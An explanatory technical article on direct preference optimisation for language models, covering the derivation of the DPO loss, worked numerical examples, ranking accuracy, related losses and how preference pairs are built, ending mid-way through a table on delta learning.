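# Direct Preference Optimisation: How Chosen and Rejected Responses Shape Direct Answers and Revisions

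## Background: preference pairs, training stages, and direct versus revised answers

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has labelled one response chosen and the other rejected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure OpenAI used for ChatGPT. Training on the pairs changes how probable each possible response is. The trained model is then used both to answer questions from scratch and to revise existing answers. Most preference pairs concern only direct answers, so their effect on revisions is not obvious.

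### The probability of a response

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write a response, the software draws one token, appends it and repeats. The probability of the whole response is therefore a product, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

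$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response of $T$ tokens, and $y_{<t}$ are the response tokens before position $t$. The letter $\pi$ stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. In this setting, the policy is the language model.

A model might answer the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" with three tokens: "Canberra", a full stop, and an invisible marker that ends the response. If the model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, each conditional on the prompt and any earlier tokens, the response has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. In natural logarithms, the product becomes a sum: −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11 = −1.02.

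Practitioners nearly always use the sum of the log probabilities, because the product of the probabilities shrinks so fast. A response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of about seven in ten billion (a log of −21). Long answers all have tiny totals, so a tiny total doesn't indicate a bad answer. Preference methods use the change in the total during training. If the probability of "Canberra" goes from 0.5 to 0.75 and those of the other two tokens don't change, the log probability of the response rises by 0.41. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to 1, so the combined probability of the other responses must fall.

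### The order of training

Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* covers the stages developers usually use to train a model. Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of mostly web pages, which gives it knowledge and fluency. But because it has learned to continue web pages, it may still respond to a question with more questions instead of an answer.

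Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with much of this. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate them by raising the probability of each response, token by token. SFT data contain no examples of what to avoid. Preference training adds these by pairing a better response with a worse one.

Many recent models then go through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as a mathematics problem with a known result or a program that must pass tests. The model tries, a checker marks the attempt, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This stage overlaps with preference training because, as Lambert points out, a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem also make a good preference pair. Teams also repeat the stages. Lambert's *Lecture 6*, from the course that accompanies the textbook, describes training after pretraining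 as many rounds of feedback and optimisation, with DPO as one of several interchangeable optimisers.

### Why the data are comparisons

Recognising the better of two answers is much easier than writing a good one. It is also easier than scoring a single answer, because one person's 7 out of 10 may be another's 5. Some teams do collect ratings, and others ask labellers how strongly they prefer one response, on a scale of five or eight steps. Lambert notes that even these teams commonly reduce the data to which response was preferred before training. "Chosen" therefore means better than the alternative shown, and the two responses in a pair can both be right or both be wrong.

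A comparison has no score attached, so a training method needs a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r$, and that the probability of preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, a labeller prefers A with probability $\sigma(1)$, or about 0.73. A gap of 3 raises this to about 0.95, and equal rewards give 0.5. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so the rewards have no natural zero.

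The model allows for disagreement, and real labellers do disagree. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, report that their trained labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. (Two independent labellers who each prefer A with probability 0.73, which corresponds to a score gap of 1, would agree on about 61% of such pairs, so the typical gap in that data was presumably wider.) The assumption of a single hidden score is more questionable, because such a score cannot represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* addresses this problem, starting from the observation that real comparisons may not follow the scoring model.

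### Classical RLHF and its cost

Ouyang and colleagues, at OpenAI, gave the best-known demonstration of RLHF with InstructGPT, a version of the GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions. They worked in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on responses written by labellers, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. They sampled between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts and had labellers rank them. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. On these pairs they trained a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, using the Bradley–Terry rule to connect the numbers to the rankings.
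3. They let the fine-tuned model write responses to a further 31,000 prompts, scored each response with the reward model, and adjusted the policy towards higher scores with a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

The policy in the third step does not chase reward alone. Leaving aside an optional term that Ouyang and colleagues added to preserve skills from pretraining, the objective is

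$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model after SFT, as measured by KL divergence. To estimate the divergence, one samples responses from the policy and averages the log of the ratio between each response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference. The divergence is zero when the two models are identical, and it rises fastest when responses that were rare under the reference become common under the policy.

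A toy example shows what the constant $\beta$ does. Suppose the reference model answers the question about Australia with "Canberra" or "Sydney", each half the time, and the rewards are 1 and 0 respectively. A policy that answers "Canberra" 90% of the time raises the average reward from 0.5 to 0.9, at a KL divergence of 0.37. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.037, well below the 0.4 gain in reward. With $\beta$ at 2, the penalty is 0.74, which is larger than the gain, so this policy scores worse than the reference model.

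Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so a policy that produces very different text can get high scores for poor responses. Without the penalty, the policy also tends to produce only a few high-scoring answers.

The results made RLHF the standard. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

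But the third step takes a lot of computation and memory. The policy has to generate fresh responses throughout training, one token at a time. The policy, the reference model and the reward model all have to be held in memory, along with a fourth network that PPO needs, the critic, which estimates the expected reward. Training could also be unstable, and Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model of 6 billion parameters partly because training one of 175 billion sometimes went wrong. When the DPO paper appeared in May 2023, many groups outside the large companies were still struggling to reproduce RLHF, and according to Lambert most of the models they called aligned had been through SFT only. DPO keeps the pairs and the reference model but combines the second and third steps into a single loss, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

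### Where the responses come from, and when

Papers on preference training often blur two distinctions. The first is between offline and online training, which differ in when the data are collected. In offline training, developers collect all the pairs beforehand, and the data stay fixed while the model learns. In online training, the model keeps producing new responses, and a reward model, a checker or a human judges them during training. Basic DPO is offline, and PPO is online.

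Preference pairs also differ in who wrote the responses. They are on-policy if the responses come from the model being trained, and off-policy if they come from other models or from people. In reinforcement learning, "on-policy" strictly means that the data for each update must come from the latest version of the policy. Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use the word more loosely, for responses from the current family of models.

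Offline pairs can be on-policy early in training. The DPO recipe in Rafailov and colleagues starts by sampling two responses per prompt from the reference model. Training starts from that same model, so the pairs are on-policy at the first update. After a few thousand updates the policy has changed, and the same pairs are now off-policy.

Many teams skip the sampling and download existing preference pairs, which is understandable when even a small contract for human preference data can cost around half a million dollars. When the model that wrote the responses is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses, to reduce the mismatch between the pairs and the reference model's own outputs.

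Training in rounds falls between the extremes. Developers sample responses, have them labelled, train offline, then sample again from the improved model. Meta collected preference data for Llama 2 in 14 such rounds. Lambert considers data from a closely related model important for good results, but concedes that the need for it "is not well documented".

### Direct answers and revisions

A direct answer is a response $y$ that the model generates from the prompt $x$ alone, with probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. A revision is a response $y_2$ that the model generates from the prompt and a draft answer $y_1$, with probability $\pi(y_2 \mid x, y_1)$.

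Suppose the prompt is "My train leaves at 14:40 and takes 95 minutes. When do I arrive?" The draft reads "You arrive at 16:05." A good revision reads "You arrive at 16:15, since 95 minutes is an hour and 35 minutes." To answer correctly the first time, the model has to give 16:15 a high probability after reading only the question, whereas to revise correctly it has to do so after also reading a confident statement that the answer is 16:05. If the user has added an objection, such as "Are you sure?", the context includes that too.

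Formally, a revision is a direct answer to a longer prompt, because a chat model receives the whole conversation as one sequence of tokens. Developers can therefore build preference pairs whose prompt includes an earlier answer. Lambert explains that in such data they normally collect the preference on the last turn only and leave the earlier turns out of the loss.

But the two probabilities can change separately. Training on pairs whose prompt is a bare question directly changes $\pi(y \mid x)$. It affects $\pi(y_2 \mid x, y_1)$ only because the same weights compute both.

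Accuracy after revision depends on how often the model corrects wrong drafts and how often it spoils right ones. If 60% of a model's drafts are right, and revision corrects 30% of the wrong drafts and spoils 10% of the right ones, 66% of its final answers are right (0.54 from drafts that stayed correct and 0.12 from corrections). If revision spoiled 25% of the right drafts instead, the figure would be 57%, and users would be better off with the drafts. When accuracy after revision changes, that figure alone is not enough to tell which of the two rates has changed.

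### Win rates

Open-ended requests often have no correct answer, so researchers compare models by win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's response to another's. Human judges are slow and costly, so the judge is commonly a language model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark in which the tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each respond to 805 instructions. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's response. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model identical to the baseline gets 50%. Each model responds once to each instruction without seeing a draft, so the win rate measures only direct answers.

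Judges of this kind strongly favour long responses. Dubois and colleagues tested the baseline model against itself, varying only the instruction about detail. The model had a win rate of 22.9% against its ordinary responses when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

The length-controlled win rate corrects for differences in response length. It uses a logistic regression, a close relative of the Bradley–Terry model, fitted to the judge's verdicts with three terms: which model wrote the response, how the two responses differ in length, and how hard the instruction is. Setting the length term to zero estimates what the win rate would have been if both responses were equally long. The range for the baseline model shrank to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between anonymous models, rose from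 0.94 to 0.98. The models that fell furthest in rank were open models trained with RLHF, which fits the suspicion that some of their earlier lead came from padding.

The length-controlled measure only partly corrects for length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with a variant of DPO scored between 23% and 29% on this measure when only the requested length changed. A gap of three or four points between two training methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better if their responses also differ much in length.

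## How the DPO loss is derived and what one training step does

The reinforcement learning step of RLHF searches for a policy that earns a high reward while staying close to the reference model. Before DPO, researchers already knew an exact formula for the best policy under any given reward. Rafailov and colleagues inverted this formula to find, for any given policy, a reward under which that policy would be best. Substituting that reward into the Bradley–Terry model gives a loss that needs only the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to the chosen and rejected responses.

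### From the RLHF objective to a loss on pairs

For a single prompt $x$, the RLHF objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right],$$

where the sum runs over every possible response. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum. Writing $r/\beta$ as $\log \exp(r/\beta)$ then brings everything under one logarithm:

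$$\min_{\pi} \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}.$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominators added up to 1 over all responses, which they generally don't. Call their sum $Z(x)$. Dividing each denominator by $Z(x)$ gives a proper probability distribution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

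and the quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The policy has no influence on $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two distributions are identical. So $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

The best policy's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then rescaled so that the total is 1. In the earlier toy example, the reference model answers "Canberra" and "Sydney" half the time each, with rewards of 1 and 0. The best policy answers "Canberra" 62% of the time if $\beta$ is 2 and 99.995% of the time if $\beta$ is 0.1.

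For a real model nobody can calculate $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every text the model could write. But the formula still gives the reward in terms of the policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging,

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Write $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one (the letters stand for "win" and "lose"). Both answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term $\beta \log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it:

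$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\Big( \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\big] - \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)\big] \Big).$$

This is the probability that a labeller picks $y_w$, for the reward under which $\pi^*$ is the best policy. The last step is ordinary maximum likelihood. Replace $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and choose the weights that make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible. It is usual to minimise the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the pairs:

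$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = \hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l), \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The implicit reward $\hat r$ is positive for a response that has become more likely than it was under the reference model and negative for one that has become less likely. The margin $m$ is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one.

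The subtitle of the DPO paper, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to the implicit reward $\hat r$. Rafailov and colleagues prove that $\hat r$ can represent any reward function, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. This constant changes neither the preferences nor the best policy. In the toy example with $\beta$ at 2, the implicit rewards of the best policy are 0.44 for "Canberra" and −0.56 for "Sydney". The original rewards were 1 and 0, so both are lower by 0.56 and the gap is still 1. A similar loss exists for rankings of three or more responses, and $Z(x)$ cancels there too.

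### One training step

A training step starts with a batch of pairs. For each pair, the software runs the policy on the prompt and the chosen response and adds up the log probabilities of the response tokens, then does the same for the rejected response. It also needs both totals from the reference model, which never changes, so developers can compute them once before training. The software uses the four totals to calculate the margin and the loss. It then calculates the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. By default, Rafailov and colleagues used batches of 64, a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$.

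The gradient for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\, \big[ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \big].$$

Training moves the weights against the gradient, so the minus sign at the front becomes a plus. The first term in the brackets is then the change that supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response would make, and the second is the reverse of the change that fine-tuning on the rejected response would make. Each update therefore combines a push to make the chosen response more likely with a push to make the rejected one less likely.

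The factor $\sigma(-m)$ sets the size of both pushes and is the probability, under the implicit reward, that the rejected response is preferred. The weight is 0.95 for a pair with a margin of −3, 0.5 at a margin of zero, and 0.05 at a margin of 3, so training concentrates on pairs that the implicit reward still orders wrongly. This weighting seems to matter in practice, because the model could degenerate when Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler method that raises one probability and lowers the other without the weighting.

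Every token in a pair gets the same weight, because the label applies to the whole response. If the two responses begin with the same words, their gradients on those words are identical and cancel. In a pair that contrasts "You arrive at 16:15" with "You arrive at 16:05", the update comes only from the point where the times differ.

### A worked example

Let $\beta$ be 0.1, and suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log probability of −40 and the rejected response −38. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so both implicit rewards and the margin between them are 0. The loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693, and the weight is 0.5. Every pair starts with the same rewards, margin, loss and weight, whatever the responses are.

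Suppose that after some training the policy gives the chosen response a log probability of −42 and the rejected response −60. The implicit rewards are 0.1 × (−42 + 40) = −0.2 and 0.1 × (−60 + 38) = −2.2, so the margin is 2.0. The loss has fallen to 0.127 and the weight to 0.119. The model has learned this pair well as measured by the loss, even though the log probability of the chosen response has fallen by 2, making the policy about seven times less likely to write it than before training.

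| State of the policy | Log probability of chosen | Log probability of rejected | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | −40 | −38 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| Both fall | −42 | −60 | 2.0 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | −30 | −48 | 2.0 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| Only chosen rises | −20 | −38 | 2.0 | 0.127 | 0.119 |

The last three rows describe very different models, but their loss is the same because it depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. Which of these models training produces depends on how an update for one response changes the probabilities of others through shared weights. The probability of the chosen response often falls.

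The example also shows how $\beta$ limits movement away from the reference model, even though the loss has no penalty term. To reach a margin of 2 with $\beta$ at 0.1, the gap between the two log probabilities must change by 20. With $\beta$ at 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, a change of 4 is enough. The weight drops as the margin grows, so with a larger $\beta$ the updates shrink while the policy is still close to the reference model.

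### When the reference model ranks a pair the wrong way round

In this example the reference model makes the rejected response about seven times more likely than the chosen one. The margin measures change from that starting point, so it can be positive while the policy still makes the rejected response more likely. For example, a policy that gives the chosen response a log-probability of −39.5 and the rejected one −38.5 has a margin of 0.1 and a loss of 0.644, which is below its starting value.

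Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, worked out how low the loss must go before the policy correctly ranks a pair that the reference model ranks wrongly. If the reference model gives the rejected response a log probability $c$ higher than the chosen one's, the loss on that pair must fall to $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$ or below. In the example, $c$ is 2 and the threshold is 0.598, which is easy to reach. The threshold drops to 0.127 when $c$ is 20 and to 0.007 when $c$ is 50. Gaps that large are plausible for long responses, whose log probabilities are sums over hundreds of tokens, and the pairs that Chen and colleagues found hardest to learn were much longer than the easy ones.

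They call the share of pairs on which a model gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one its ranking accuracy. Several well-known models trained with DPO or RLHF scored below 60% on common preference datasets. To find out how much of this was unavoidable, Chen and colleagues calculated the accuracy that perfect optimisation would give. If a proportion $\alpha$ of labellers prefers the chosen response, the ideal policy satisfies

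$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left( \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \right)^{1/\beta}.$$

When $\beta$ is 0.1 and 73% of labellers agree, the last factor is about 21,000, which is enough to overturn most errors in the reference model. On one dataset that records the proportion of labellers who agree, Zephyr-7B-DPO, an open model trained with DPO, had an actual ranking accuracy of 42%, compared with an ideal accuracy of 99% at the median of the $\beta$ values tried.

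The score is below chance partly because chosen responses tend to be longer, and every extra token lowers the total log probability. When log probabilities were averaged per token, the model scored 54% against an ideal of 98%, so most of the gap remained.

To see how it arises, Chen and colleagues trained three models on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. In the run they describe in most detail, which used the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the loss fell steadily. But at the point of lowest validation loss, where a developer would normally stop, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the improvement came from widening the margins on pairs already in the right order. The ideal policy is therefore a poor guide to what a normal training run produces.

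A low ranking accuracy is not clearly a defect. The RLHF objective requires only that the ratio between the two responses' probabilities move by the right amount, not that the chosen response end up more likely than the rejected one. A good answer in unusual wording can reasonably stay less likely than a mediocre answer in stock phrases. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality either. In their runs, it rose with the win rate early in training but later kept rising while the win rate fell. Still, the policy's probabilities determine which responses users receive, whatever its implicit rewards are. Reward accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive reward margin, counts a pair as learned even if the rejected response is still more likely.

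Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* that training signal is lost here, a problem they call "premature satisfaction". In their example, $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model gives the chosen response a log probability 3 below that of the rejected one. Once the policy has narrowed this gap to 1, the margin is 2 and the weight has dropped to 0.119, although the policy still ranks the pair in the wrong order. A better reference model helps only a little. They tested three versions of Llama-3-8B on about 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and even the strongest, which had already been through preference training, ranked about 45% of the pairs wrongly.

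Their remedy, HyPO, changes only the reference term. When the reference model ranks a pair wrongly, HyPO treats the reference as neutral, so the margin depends on the policy alone. On other pairs it is identical to DPO. With all other settings equal, models ranked 60.4% of held-out pairs correctly after HyPO and 55.9% after DPO. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 28.8% with HyPO, up from 24.3% with DPO. Yuan and colleagues also report 34.7%, but that version adds a stronger reference model and a fixed target margin, so the change to the reference term accounts for less than half of the total gain.

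It would be wrong to read this as proof of premature satisfaction.

The illustration uses a $\beta$ of 1, but the comparison used 0.01. At 0.01, the policy's margin has to exceed the reference model's by 200 before the weight drops to 0.119. A simpler explanation is that HyPO gives misranked pairs more weight from the first step. At the same $\beta$, a pair that the reference model misranks by 100 starts with a weight of 0.73 instead of 0.5. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge the risk that, when the label is wrong and the reference model is right, HyPO pushes the policy harder towards the worse answer. Labellers disagree often enough that such pairs can't be rare.

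### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks in 2023, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In all three, the model wrote from the prompt alone, with no earlier draft to revise.

The first task was to continue a film review in a positive tone, given the first two to eight tokens of a review from IMDb. A version of GPT-2 wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and a sentiment classifier labelled the six possible pairs in each set of four. Because the classifier was the true reward, the researchers could measure how much reward each method gained for a given KL divergence from the reference model. Across 22 training runs with different settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence, beating even a version of PPO that had direct access to the classifier's scores. DPO and PPO aim at the same objective, so this result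 compares how well they optimise it.

The summarisation experiment trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, using Reddit posts and existing human preferences between summaries. GPT-4 then compared the model's summaries with ones written by people. DPO had a win rate of about 61% and PPO 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. At higher temperatures, PPO could fall to the level of the original GPT-J, while DPO held up much better. On news articles, which were not in the training data for either method, DPO had a win rate of 36% and PPO 26%.

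In direct comparisons, human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's 54% of the time when its prompt specified a concise summary, but only 47% when the prompt didn't mention concision. Changing GPT-4's prompt was therefore enough to reverse DPO's lead, and the human result is better evidence for it.

The dialogue task used Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations, each ending in a chosen and a rejected response. Fine-tuning Pythia-2.8B on the chosen responses produced the reference model, which was then trained with DPO. GPT-4 compared the new responses with the chosen responses in the test set. Of the methods that used a practical amount of computation, only DPO improved on the chosen responses. It did about as well as sampling 128 responses and keeping the one a reward model scored highest, which takes far too much computation for everyday use. The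 comparison with PPO was weak because the only PPO model tested was a public one that did no better than the base Pythia model.

These experiments showed that a simple loss with almost no tuning could match a much more complicated procedure on small models. They didn't show which method is better when both are tuned well.

### The general form and four related losses

Nothing in the approach requires the logarithm of a sigmoid. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, start from the observation that fitting a reward to pairs is a classification problem, in which the task is to predict which of two responses the labeller chose. Statisticians have many losses for classification, and each gives a preference method of the form

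$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[g(m)\big],$$

where $g$ is a convex function that slopes downwards at $m = 0$, so that training begins by raising the margin. DPO uses $g(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m})$, which is $-\log\sigma(m)$ in another notation. The hinge function $\max(0, 1-m)$ gives a version of SLiC, and the square $(m-1)^2$ gives IPO, a method meant to limit overfitting.

The choice of $g$ determines how training affects pairs that the model has already learned. DPO's function keeps falling as the margin grows, so training always favours a larger margin, though more and more weakly. The hinge is flat beyond a margin of 1, so training stops increasing the margin there. The square rises again beyond 1, so training reduces larger margins back towards 1.

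These differences matter less near the start of training. For a small margin $m$, DPO's loss is approximately $0.693 - 0.5m + 0.125m^2$. The middle term rewards a larger margin, and the last term penalises margins far from zero, which keeps the policy near the reference model. Tang and colleagues show that the KL penalty in RLHF has the same gradient as a squared penalty of this kind, except that the KL penalty averages over responses the policy generates, while the offline penalty averages over responses in the dataset. The two penalties rise and fall together while the policy is near the reference model, but may not once it has moved away.

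In their summarisation experiments, with a separate 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge, the different functions reached similar peak performance but at different values of $\beta$, about 1 for the square and about 10 for most of the others. Comparing two losses at the same $\beta$ can therefore be misleading.

Other methods alter more than the function $g$, and some need different data:

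- **SLiC-HF** needs pairs and, in addition, a good response to imitate. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, apply the hinge to the policy's own log probabilities, without a reference model, and rely on a supervised fine-tuning term to keep the policy close to where it started.
- **KTO** needs only single responses labelled good or bad. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, compare each response's implicit reward with a baseline instead of with a rejected response, and they matched DPO while using up to 90% fewer good examples.
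- **ORPO** needs pairs but no reference model and no separate SFT stage. As *RainbowPO* (2024) sets out, its loss adds to the usual SFT term a comparison of the odds of the two responses, $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is a per-token average probability. *ORPO* (2024) argues that odds suppress rejected responses less severely than plain probabilities would, which matters when the model is still learning the task.
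- **APO** needs the same pairs as DPO. According to Yuan and colleagues, it keeps DPO's form and adds explicit limits on how far the likelihood of the chosen or rejected response can drift, so it addresses the freedom that the worked example exposed.

### What the derivation assumes

The derivation shows that, under several assumptions, the policy with the lowest DPO loss is also the best policy for the RLHF objective.

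One assumption behind the DPO loss is that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a single hidden reward for each response. This assumption fails when labellers have different tastes. Suppose 60% of labellers value response A at 2 points more than response B, and the other 40% value B at 5 points more than A. On average B is better by 0.8 points. But the sigmoid flattens out for large gaps, so the minority's stronger preference adds little to B's share of wins, and A wins 53% of comparisons. DPO would therefore favour A. More data wouldn't help, because *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that no method can learn the ranking by average reward from such comparisons without information about who made them.

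A related problem is that most datasets record only one verdict per pair. Taken literally, that verdict means that 100% of labellers prefer the chosen response. Under Bradley–Terry, this implies an infinite reward gap, so the loss on the pair has no minimum and the margin can grow without limit.

The derivation also assumes the policy can assign any probability to any response. A real network has a fixed number of weights that all responses share, so it may be unable to represent the best policy. Even if it can, training still has to find it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimum, and the ranking experiments showed that developers stop training long before they reach it.

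Finally, the pairs have to cover the responses that matter. Suppose the reference model answers the question about Australia's capital with "Canberra" 45% of the time, "Sydney" 45% and "Melbourne" 10%, and the dataset contains only pairs of "Canberra" over "Sydney". Consider two policies:

| Policy | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | DPO margin ($\beta$ = 0.1) | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
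| A | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| B | 8% | 1% | 91% | 0.21 | 1.83 |

Both policies make "Canberra" eight times as likely as "Sydney", so they have the same loss. But Policy B gives a wrong answer 92% of the time, and its implicit reward is highest for "Melbourne", which no labeller compared with another answer.

According to the theory that Raheja and Pochhi summarise, offline methods such as DPO can guarantee the best policy only if their data cover the responses of every policy that training might reach, whereas online methods such as PPO need data covering only the best policy's responses. In the example, a policy that drifted towards "Melbourne" during PPO training would start to write it. The reward model would then score that answer, and the KL penalty, which PPO computes on the policy's own responses, would rise.

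## How chosen and rejected responses are produced, and what their difference teaches

The DPO loss depends on which response was chosen but not on why. If the chosen responses in a dataset are usually more accurate and also usually longer, training rewards both accuracy and length. The way developers produce the pairs therefore determines which differences are consistent enough for a model to learn.

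### Several models and a judge

Most commonly, several models answer each prompt and another language model judges the answers. UltraFeedback, the dataset behind the HyPO experiments, came about in this way. So did the preference data for Tülu 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, describe the Tülu 3 procedure:

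1. The developers collected 271,000 prompts.
2. Strong models, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 72 billion, responded to them.
3. GPT-4o scored the responses, at a cost of about $10,000.
4. The highest-scoring response to a prompt became the chosen one, and a lower-scoring response became the rejected one.

With this method, the same model can write the chosen response to one prompt and the rejected response to another, so its style appears in both. But Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* that superficial features such as length and formatting often sway LLM judges, as does a resemblance to the judge's own writing. Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators only about 65% of the time.

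The chosen response can also be poor by the standards of the model being trained. About 80% of the chosen responses in UltraFeedback come from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, according to D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to imitate those responses would probably make it worse. The effect of training it to prefer them to even worse responses is less clear.

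### Delta learning: a stronger model's response over a weaker one's

Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model rated close to or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then trained two Llama models on the remaining data. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs instead raised it to 64.5. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 57.8 before training, 54.0 after fine-tuning and 59.0 after DPO.

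The delta learning hypothesis is that the gap in quality between two responses (the delta) can improve a model even when neither is better than what the model already writes. The clearest demonstration is a toy experiment in which Geng and colleagues defined quality as the number of bold section headings in a response. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 headings per response.

| Training | Headings in chosen | Headings in rejected | Headings written afterwards |
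|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3 | none used | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

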